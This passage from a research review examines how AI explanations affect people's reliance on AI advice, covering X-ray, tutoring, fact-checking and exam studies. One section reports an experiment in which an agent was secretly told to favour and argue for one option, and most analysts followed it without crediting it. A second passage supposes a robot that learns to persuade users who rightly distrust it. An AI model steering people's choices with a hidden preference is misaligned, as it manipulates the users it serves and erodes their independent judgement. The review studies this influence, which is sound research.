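Written explanations on their own significantly increased overreliance. Adding a heat map reduced this effect, and the combination was the most useful form of explanation in the study. The map may have helped by giving people a way to check the text. If the text describes a shadow at the base of the lung and the map highlights the heart, the reader has reason to be suspicious. In the dog-breed experiment by Naiseh and colleagues, adding text to a heat map made people accept more wrong answers. The two results are compatible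 if text makes people more willing to accept advice and a heat map makes them less willing.

Heat maps alone have a mixed record in medicine. Kayser and colleagues cite one study in which visual explanations helped people who were not specialists in the task, and another in which maps of suspected lung nodules did not improve performance.

The study also had three experienced radiologists rate the quality of each explanation from 1 to 7, based on how much of it was medically correct. They rated this separately from whether the AI's finding was right. The table shows how quality affected participants' decisions.

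| AI's finding | Content of the explanation | Effect on participants |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Mostly correct | Helped them accept the finding |
| Right | Mostly incorrect | Made them doubt a right finding |
| Wrong | Mostly incorrect | Helped them notice the error |
| Wrong | Mostly correct | Misled them into agreeing |

In the last row, a correct explanation did harm. Suppose the AI wrongly suggests pneumonia and explains, "There is a patchy shadow at the base of the left lung." The shadow is there, but a partly collapsed lung can also cause one. A doctor who checks the scan will see the shadow and may become more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

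A developer who makes explanations more accurate without also improving the AI's diagnoses could therefore leave doctors worse at catching errors, because fewer wrong diagnoses would come with an obvious mistake in the text. The study can't show how often this would happen in a hospital, because the researchers chose cases to cover the full range of explanation quality evenly. Participants were also asked after each X-ray how useful the explanation had been, which probably made them read more carefully than they would on a busy ward.

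In the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, GPT-4o's reasons also misled medical students when its advice was wrong. Neither study tested specialists, who might have recognised that the shadow could have several causes.

### Tutors who trusted their own judgement

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Everyone judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise names something specific the student did and credits their effort, so "good job" is too general. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had decided the right answers.

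Participants judged 20 responses under each of five conditions: without AI, with GPT-4's verdict alone, and with the verdict plus written reasons, highlighted phrases or both. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 80%. The table shows the results for the verdict with and without written reasons. Agreement with correct advice is calculated from accuracy and error recovery.

| Group | What they saw | Agreement with correct advice | Error recovery | Accuracy | Time per case |
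|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | Verdict | 79.4% | 34.0% | 70.3% | 5.9 s |
| Tutors | Verdict and reasons | 84.5% | 25.0% | 72.6% | 10.3 s |
| Prolific | Verdict | 86.6% | 24.5% | 74.2% | 6.9 s |
| Prolific | Verdict and reasons | 88.4% | 20.3% | 74.8% | 11.9 s |

Written reasons, unlike highlighted phrases, made participants follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy, but both made participants slower. Written reasons increased the average time per case by more than 70% in both groups.

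The tutors rejected more correct advice than the Prolific group and were less accurate overall. Chen and colleagues present this as a paradox of expertise, but the tutors may not have had much of an advantage. Without AI, they were right 69.6% of the time and the Prolific group 71.4%, not a significant difference. Everyone had just completed a short course on effective praise, so the Prolific group knew the rules too. The tutors were also much younger (22 on average, compared with 39), and age or attitudes to technology could have affected how they used the advice.

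The result is therefore better evidence about confidence than about skill. The tutors seem to have relied on their own judgement as experts would, but they were no more accurate than beginners. Vaccaro and colleagues found complementary performance when people were more accurate than the AI, whereas every group here, including the tutors, scored below the AI's 80%.

On the cases the AI got wrong, the tutors were wrong 51.6% of the time even without AI, so its advice did not cause all of their errors. Seeing the AI's wrong verdict raised their error rate to 66%, and seeing its reasons as well raised it to 75%. As in the proposal screening, the recommendation had a larger effect than the explanation.

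### Analysts and an agent with a hidden preference

In 2026, the Anthropic researchers Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin tested how an AI agent influences people with more technical training. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 50 analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to study a fictional advice programme for farmers. The analysts specialised in causal inference, which uses data to work out what causes what. They had to recommend whether to expand or end the programme.

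Each analyst made four decisions about method, such as whether to calculate the results for all farms in the cooperative or only for those in the programme. Each decision had two reasonable options, and the researchers secretly instructed the agent to favour one, chosen at random. The agent had to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and to change its position if the evidence went against it.

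The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agent had no influence. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative (86% against 14%). Across the four decisions, the share who chose the agent's option ranged from 81% for the choice of farms to 92% for the measure of productivity, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

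Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent argued for an option. They changed their minds 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. When asked afterwards to explain their choices, 77% of the analysts used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% said the arguments came from the AI.

Just over half (52%) thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced them about as much as it had the others. Asking professionals whether they relied on an AI may therefore reveal little about whether they did.

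Both options were defensible, so the trial could not measure overreliance or error recovery, and its results do not show that the analysts made mistakes. As TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out, following a convincing and methodologically sound argument does not mean giving up one's independence. A junior analyst who accepted a colleague's sensible suggestion would look the same in these figures.

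The trial reports also describe no group in which the agent named its preferred option without arguing for it, so the 86% can't be credited to the arguments. Some analysts may have found them convincing, while others may have accepted the agent's choice because it was the first one offered or because they assumed Claude knew best. Claude Code can also write the analysis, so accepting its preferred method may have been less work.

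The analysts' repetition of the agent's arguments doesn't show that the arguments persuaded them, either. An analyst who chose an option for convenience could have repeated the agent's argument when the researchers asked for a reason. In the proposal screening, a recommendation without an explanation raised agreement with GPT-4 by about 20 percentage points, so a large part of the effect on the analysts might also have appeared without any arguments. Researchers could test this by giving one group an agent that only names its preferred method and another group an agent that also argues for it.

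The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it didn't. In the main analysis, its effect on the overall recommendation was not statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.069). By then, the analysts had calculated how much the programme raised productivity and could compare the result with a set threshold of 3% to 4%. The agent could still affect the recommendation indirectly, because the result depended on the methods it had argued for.

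Another 11 analysts worked without an agent. Six of them made serious errors in method, compared with three of the 50 who used one, and their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those with an agent. They had chosen to work alone and had less experience on average, so the comparison doesn't show that the agent prevented errors. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* notes that the main result comes from a trial of only one task, and that the researchers had deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences to make their influence measurable, so an ordinary agent may influence analysts less.

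### Time pressure, expertise and access to evidence

The four studies differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can suggest explanations but not prove them.

| Task | Pace | Participants | Evidence they could check | Effect of adding written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening proposals | Rapid | Experts and community screeners | The application | More wrong rejections, no gain in accuracy |
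| Reading X-rays | 80 images with breaks | Doctors and medical students | The image | More overreliance when shown without a heat map |
| Judging praise | About 6 to 12 seconds per case | Tutors and Prolific participants | The tutor's words | More agreement with right and wrong advice |
| Evaluating a farm programme | About an hour in total | Causal-inference analysts | The programme's data | Not measured separately |

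Time pressure may explain the effect of written reasons, but none of these studies varied how much time people had. Lane and Boussioux's August 2025 abstract of *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* connects the effect with the high mental load of rapid screening. The analysts, though, had more than an hour and still usually chose the agent's option. In the tutoring study, participants spent several seconds longer on each case when they had written reasons, but caught fewer of the AI's errors. They may have spent the extra time reading the reasons instead of rereading the tutor's words.

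Expertise protected people less than one might expect. Written reasons influenced the experts and the community screeners in much the same way, though the "experts" in that study were MIT Solve employees, sponsors or reviewers who did not necessarily know about health care. Without AI, trained tutors were no more accurate than beginners. The analysts were probably the most skilled at their task, but they could not use that skill to find a single right answer when both options were reasonable. These studies therefore leave open how specialists respond when an AI gives them a bad argument on a subject they know well. In the bird study, expertise did affect how people relied on the AI's advice.

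Access to evidence seems to matter more, provided the evidence can settle the question. The screeners could always see the application, and GPT-4's reasons swayed them only on matters of opinion. The analysts followed the agent closely on choices of method, which the data could not settle, and less closely once they had a result to compare with a threshold. The doctors could see the shadow on the X-ray, but they could not tell from the shadow alone which disease had caused it.

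People can still miss errors in advice they are able to check. The tutoring participants had the complete response in front of them, and the drone operators described earlier had a map that showed what the program had missed, but better explanations did not help either group catch more mistakes. Researchers could test the role of evidence directly by giving screeners the same reasons with and without a link from each reason to the relevant passage in the application.

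## Ways of presenting explanations that help people catch errors

Besides linking reasons to their sources, designers can show the evidence itself, add arguments against the recommendation, or make people think before they see it.

Some changes only make people more sceptical. Suppose a hospital displays "This advice may be wrong" above every recommendation. The share of right recommendations that its doctors follow then falls by 10 percentage points, and the share of wrong ones that they correct rises by 10 points. Error recovery has improved, but if the system is right 80% of the time, joint accuracy falls by 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 10 = 6 points.

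### Links to sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. The participants looked for sources and grew suspicious when an explanation contradicted itself. The researchers then ran an experiment in which 308 people each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, helped by an AI called Theta that was right half the time.

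GPT-4o wrote Theta's explanations in the summer of 2024. To get an explanation for a wrong answer, the researchers asked GPT-4o why that answer was correct. The links came from the AI search engine Perplexity and led to real web pages, most of them accurate. The last two columns of the table cover only the questions that Theta got wrong.

| What participants saw | Agreement with correct advice | Error recovery | Confidence (1 to 7) | Time |
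|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 4.92 | 53 s |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 5.47 | 63 s |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 5.43 | 83 s |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 5.61 | 86 s |

Explanations alone made people accept more answers, right or wrong. Links alone improved both error recovery and agreement with correct advice. When participants already had an explanation, adding links raised error recovery by about six points and barely changed agreement with correct advice. Error recovery was low in every group because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong.

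Links without an explanation gave the best error recovery. By the accuracy formula, however, people would be right more often with both links and explanations when the AI is right more than 57% of the time. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would be right in 74% of cases with both and in 69% with links alone.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. On the questions Theta got wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time when they opened a link and 24.2% when they had links but opened none. Those who opened links may have been more careful to begin with. Others took the presence of links as a sign of quality, and 29 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta because it gave no sources. Invented or irrelevant links, which Kim and colleagues did not test, could easily mislead such readers.

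### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. In one, the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A reader can tell from those figures alone that the share is about half.

Participants rejected the wrong answer 30.3% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% of the time when it was consistent. However, the contradictions appeared in the explanations for three particular questions rather than being planted by the researchers, and those questions may have been easier for other reasons too.

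Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect contradictions in explanations and highlight them for the reader. This would help readers catch an error only when the explanation contains a contradiction, and nine of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained none.

### Evidence on the same screen

If few people follow links, a designer can put the evidence beside the recommendation. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people check eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. The language model Qwen2.5-14B judged each claim true or false and gave its degree of certainty. Participants could click once to open, in the same window, the two documents the model had used.

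The recommendation-only group read text that just restated the verdict and the model's certainty. A second group read why the evidence supported the verdict. A third group read which passages agreed or conflicted and how this affected the model's certainty. The researchers expected this explanation of uncertainty to reduce overreliance.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Opened every document |
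|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often people used the model's verdicts, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. Some participants understandably found the explanations of uncertainty confusing. For example, the explanation for the windmill claim listed one passage that made the model more certain and two that made it less certain, and two of the three came from the same sentence.

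Only three participants never opened a document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, participants opened a link on only about a quarter of the questions that had one. But people with a written explanation were less likely to open both documents every time. A summary saves reading, but it can also lead people to skip the check that would reveal a mistake in it.

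Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helped people evaluate the model's output. Their experiment can't show how much it helped, because every group had the evidence. It also measured overreliance rather than error recovery, because participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research, and those who rejected a wrong verdict did not have to find the right one.

An early version of the task asked participants whether each claim was true or false. The first testers focused on the documents and paid little attention to the model, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit per claim. When the evidence is short and conclusive, people may hardly need the recommendation.

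Longer documents are harder to check. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for checking a language model's answers against long scientific papers. It splits an answer into separate claims and matches each one with claims and evidence in the papers behind it. The reader can see which parts of the answer have no match. Red cards show relevant claims from the papers that the answer leaves out, which ordinary citations can't do.

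Twenty-six NASA scientists and engineers used PaperTrail for one task and ordinary citations for another. Each task was to edit a text of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars missions. With PaperTrail, their trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but they kept about as much of its text (75%) as they did with citations (73%). They also rated PaperTrail harder to use.

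The researchers asked participants to aim for 20 minutes per task, and more than half mentioned a lack of time. One wrote that the time limit made them depend on the AI more. Several also complained about slow responses or a cluttered screen, so people might act differently if they had more time and a faster version.

The amount of text that people keep is a poor measure of whether they catch errors. Changing "36 crew members" to "50" may correct the only serious mistake in a text, and an engineer could rewrite every sentence without making that change. The study shows that a detailed display of evidence can make experts more cautious in their opinions without making them edit more, but it does not show whether they corrected more errors.

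### Arguments for and against

Palod and colleagues chose to study readers who had no way to check an answer. They showed high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, along with answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each participant saw eight answers, four of them correct, and earned 25 cents for each one they accurately judged as right or wrong.

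Five groups of 25 people saw the answers. One group saw nothing else, and the other four each saw one addition, which was R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was right, or a two-sided explanation. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the two-sided explanation, with up to 250 words on why the answer might be right and up to 250 on why it might be wrong. The objections should show readers where to look for a mistake and remind them that a fluent argument doesn't prove the answer is right.

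| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The group shown the two-sided explanation accepted the smallest share of wrong answers, but that share was only 7.3 percentage points lower than the answer-only group's. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the difference is about seven judgements, and the margin of error is at least 14 points either way. The result is promising but could easily be due to chance.

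In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing the reasoning trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points but barely changed acceptance of wrong ones, which was 54.0% with the trace and 54.2% without it. They also conclude that traces make people accept more answers regardless of whether they are right, but these figures do not support that for wrong answers. By the same figures, people who read the trace were as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as people who read both sides.

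When readers found the trace helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they did not, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. A confusing trace may sometimes be a sign of a wrong answer, in which case readers who reject the answer because they can't follow the trace will often be right.

The paper's sample text suggests a weakness of two-sided explanations. R1 had solved an integral correctly, but V3 still had to write reasons why the answer might be wrong, because the prompt requires them for every answer. V3 listed mistakes that someone could make, such as confusing 1 and −1, without finding any in R1's answer. A student who can follow the mathematics will see that these objections don't apply, but one who can't may notice only that there are objections.

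Two-sided explanations seemed to help most when participants thought they might be able to solve the problem with more time. Those participants judged correctly 64.0% of the time with both sides and 47.4% with the answer alone. People who said they knew the answer immediately did worse with both sides (61.5%) than with the answer alone (80.0%). Both comparisons rest on even fewer judgements. A two-sided explanation can also be twice as long as a one-sided one, which is a drawback for a doctor with many patients to see.

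### Answering first or waiting

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, changed when people saw the explanation without changing the explanation itself. They argued that people rarely think through each recommendation and instead form a general rule about when to follow the AI. Hospitals already use checklists and pauses to interrupt such habits in diagnosis, and they adapted the idea to AI advice.

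Their 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals. They had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by the estimated reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour. Two groups saw this immediately, one of them with a confidence score whenever the AI was uncertain. A sixth group worked without AI. The other three groups used designs meant to make people think:

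- Participants made their own choice first, then saw the AI's suggestion and explanation and could change their answer.
- Participants waited 30 seconds while a message told them that the AI was processing the image.
- Participants saw the suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button.

Taken together, these three designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the explanation immediately. People still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better alone. Less overreliance also does not guarantee that as many errors were corrected, because people chose from about ten ingredients and could reject a wrong suggestion but still pick another wrong ingredient.

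Each design probably works for a different reason. People who have already committed to an answer have a reason to look closely when the AI disagrees. A delay gives people time to form a view and makes it less convenient to accept advice unread, as the cost-benefit account would predict. Some of the button's effect may come from people who never click it. They can't follow wrong suggestions they don't see, though they would also miss the right ones. Such people may be common, since participants in the vehicle experiments usually left an optional display closed.

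Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which they found harder to use and liked and trusted less. If a hospital chose its software by asking doctors which version they preferred, it might reject the one that prevented the most mistakes. The designs also gave more help to people who enjoy demanding mental work than to people who don't, so those most inclined to accept advice without thinking may benefit least.

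A 30-second delay would also quadruple the time that tutors in the study by Chen, Li and colleagues needed to judge a case with written reasons, from about ten seconds to about 40. Delays therefore make more sense for a few important decisions than for hundreds of routine ones.

All five groups with AI in the meal experiment received explanations, so the comparison shows the effect of making people think. A 30-second wait before a recommendation with no explanation might have worked just as well.

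### Catching errors or following less advice

The table shows the changes in percentage points, calculated from the results above. Designs that help people tell right advice from wrong advice raise at least one column and lower the other by less, if at all.

| Design | Compared with | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | Answer only | +6.2 | +10.0 |
| Links and explanation | Explanation only | +1.7 | +5.9 |
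| Two-sided explanation | Answer only | +7.3 | +7.3 |
| Two-sided explanation | One-sided explanation | −6.3 | +11.1 |
| Explanation of uncertainty | Verdict and certainty | −1.4 | +3.4 |

Links to sources have the best evidence of improving error recovery. The experiment was fairly large, the researchers registered their analysis in advance, and error recovery improved without participants rejecting more right answers. The improvement still depends on the links being good.

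Participants accepted 57.3% of all answers both with two-sided explanations and with the answer alone. If the differences are real, two-sided explanations made people better at choosing which answers to accept without making them rely on the AI less overall. But they also made people accept fewer right answers than one-sided explanations did. If people behaved the same way at other levels of AI accuracy, one-sided explanations would lead to more accurate judgements once the AI was right more than about 64% of the time.

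Other designs have mainly lowered reliance. Martin-Boyle and colleagues summarise an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which highlighting uncertain words or withholding the direct answer reduced overreliance but did not reliably improve appropriate reliance. Bansal and colleagues found a similar result when they added reasons for the AI's second choice. PaperTrail lowered trust without measurably lowering reliance. Cohen and colleagues and Mishra and colleagues tested probability displays and separate verdicts, which had no clear benefit for error recovery.

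### Evidence without a recommendation

In 2023, Tim Miller, who had argued that people want explanations that compare alternatives, proposed going further than two-sided explanations. Warren and colleagues describe his proposal, evaluative AI, as a system that gives evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. The operator weighs the evidence and decides. She may find it easier to consider all the options when she has no recommendation to accept or defend.

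Warren and colleagues trace the proposal to earlier work on "weight of evidence", a measure of how strongly a finding favours one hypothesis over another. For a finding e and two hypotheses h₁ and h₂, the weight is

w = ln( P(e | h₁) / P(e | h₂) )

A positive weight favours h₁ and a negative one favours h₂. In the X-ray example, the AI suggested pneumonia because of a shadow that a partly collapsed lung could also have caused. The following figures are invented.

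| Finding | Patients with pneumonia who have it | Patients with a partly collapsed lung who have it | Weight for pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow at the base of the left lung | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| High fever | 60% | 10% | +1.8 |
| Windpipe pulled to the left | 5% | 40% | −2.1 |

An explanation that gives only the case for pneumonia can truthfully mention the shadow and the fever. The table shows that the shadow doesn't help to decide between the two diagnoses and that the windpipe finding favours a collapsed lung. If the findings are independent, their weights add up to about −0.3, which slightly favours a collapsed lung. A system that displayed this total would come close to recommending a diagnosis again.

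Researchers who test such a design can't measure error recovery or agreement with correct advice, because there is no advice to accept or reject. They have to compare people's accuracy with that of a group shown only the recommendation. That group is hard to outperform, since most of the benefit in earlier experiments came from the recommendation itself. If an AI is right 95% of the time and its users 70% of the time, hiding its recommendation could lose more right answers than careful reading would add.

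Warren and colleagues describe the proposal as theoretical and note that few studies have examined the role of evidence empirically. Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment resembles the proposal in that ChatGPT-5's explanations covered all four options. But the students also saw a recommendation, so the experiment tested explanations that compare options, not the effect of leaving the choice open.

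### Explaining only when it is worth the effort

Constant explanations take time to read, and people may learn to ignore them. In *Design of Human-Aware Robotic Decision Support Systems*, Natarajan, Xue and colleagues propose a robot that decides when to offer advice, whether to explain it and which kind of explanation to use. They plan to test it with Mastermind, a game in which the player tries to find a secret four-colour code in as few turns as possible. The robot suggests a guess, which may be a poor one, and the player accepts or rejects it.

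Like the robot scout, this robot uses a POMDP, but it also estimates how much the player trusts it and how well she could play alone. After every turn, it updates these estimates based on whether she accepted its suggestion and how her guess turned out.

In an invented case, the robot starts with a 50% probability that a player trusts it. Trusting players accept 90% of its suggestions and distrustful ones 40%. If she rejects the first suggestion, the probability that she trusts the robot falls to

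P(trusts | rejects) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

A skilled player may also reject the robot's suggestion because she saw a better guess. If her own guesses keep ruling out many codes, the robot should raise its estimate of her ability. It can also learn which kinds of explanation affect her decisions and favour those.

The robot then chooses the action with the best balance of progress and effort. Natarajan and colleagues define the reward as

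R = α × (extra progress with the robot's help) − β × (effort of evaluating the help)

where α and β set the importance of each part. Suppose both are 1 and an explanation takes 0.10 units of effort. It adds 0.40 units of progress for a distrustful player, who would otherwise reject a good suggestion, but only 0.05 for a trusting one. With a 14% probability of trust, the expected progress is about 0.35, so the robot explains. If the probability rises to 90%, the expected progress is only 0.085, so the robot saves her the reading.

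This works well if the suggestion is good. If it is bad, the player who trusts the robot is the one who most needs a reason to doubt it, but the robot has decided not to explain. To help her, it would have to detect that its suggestion may be poor and predict that an explanation would make her notice. If the robot overestimates the quality of its advice, it could become good at persuading people who were right to distrust it.

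The paper reports preliminary data from 36 people, collected before the researchers had trained the adaptive robot, so it does not show whether adaptive timing works. Participants saw explanations of which features mattered, what would happen otherwise or how confident the robot was. Explanations of which features mattered led strong players to accept fewer bad suggestions and reject fewer good ones. Among weaker players, the paper reports only that they rejected fewer good suggestions. Better timing would do little for these players unless the robot also had an explanation that helped them recognise a bad suggestion.
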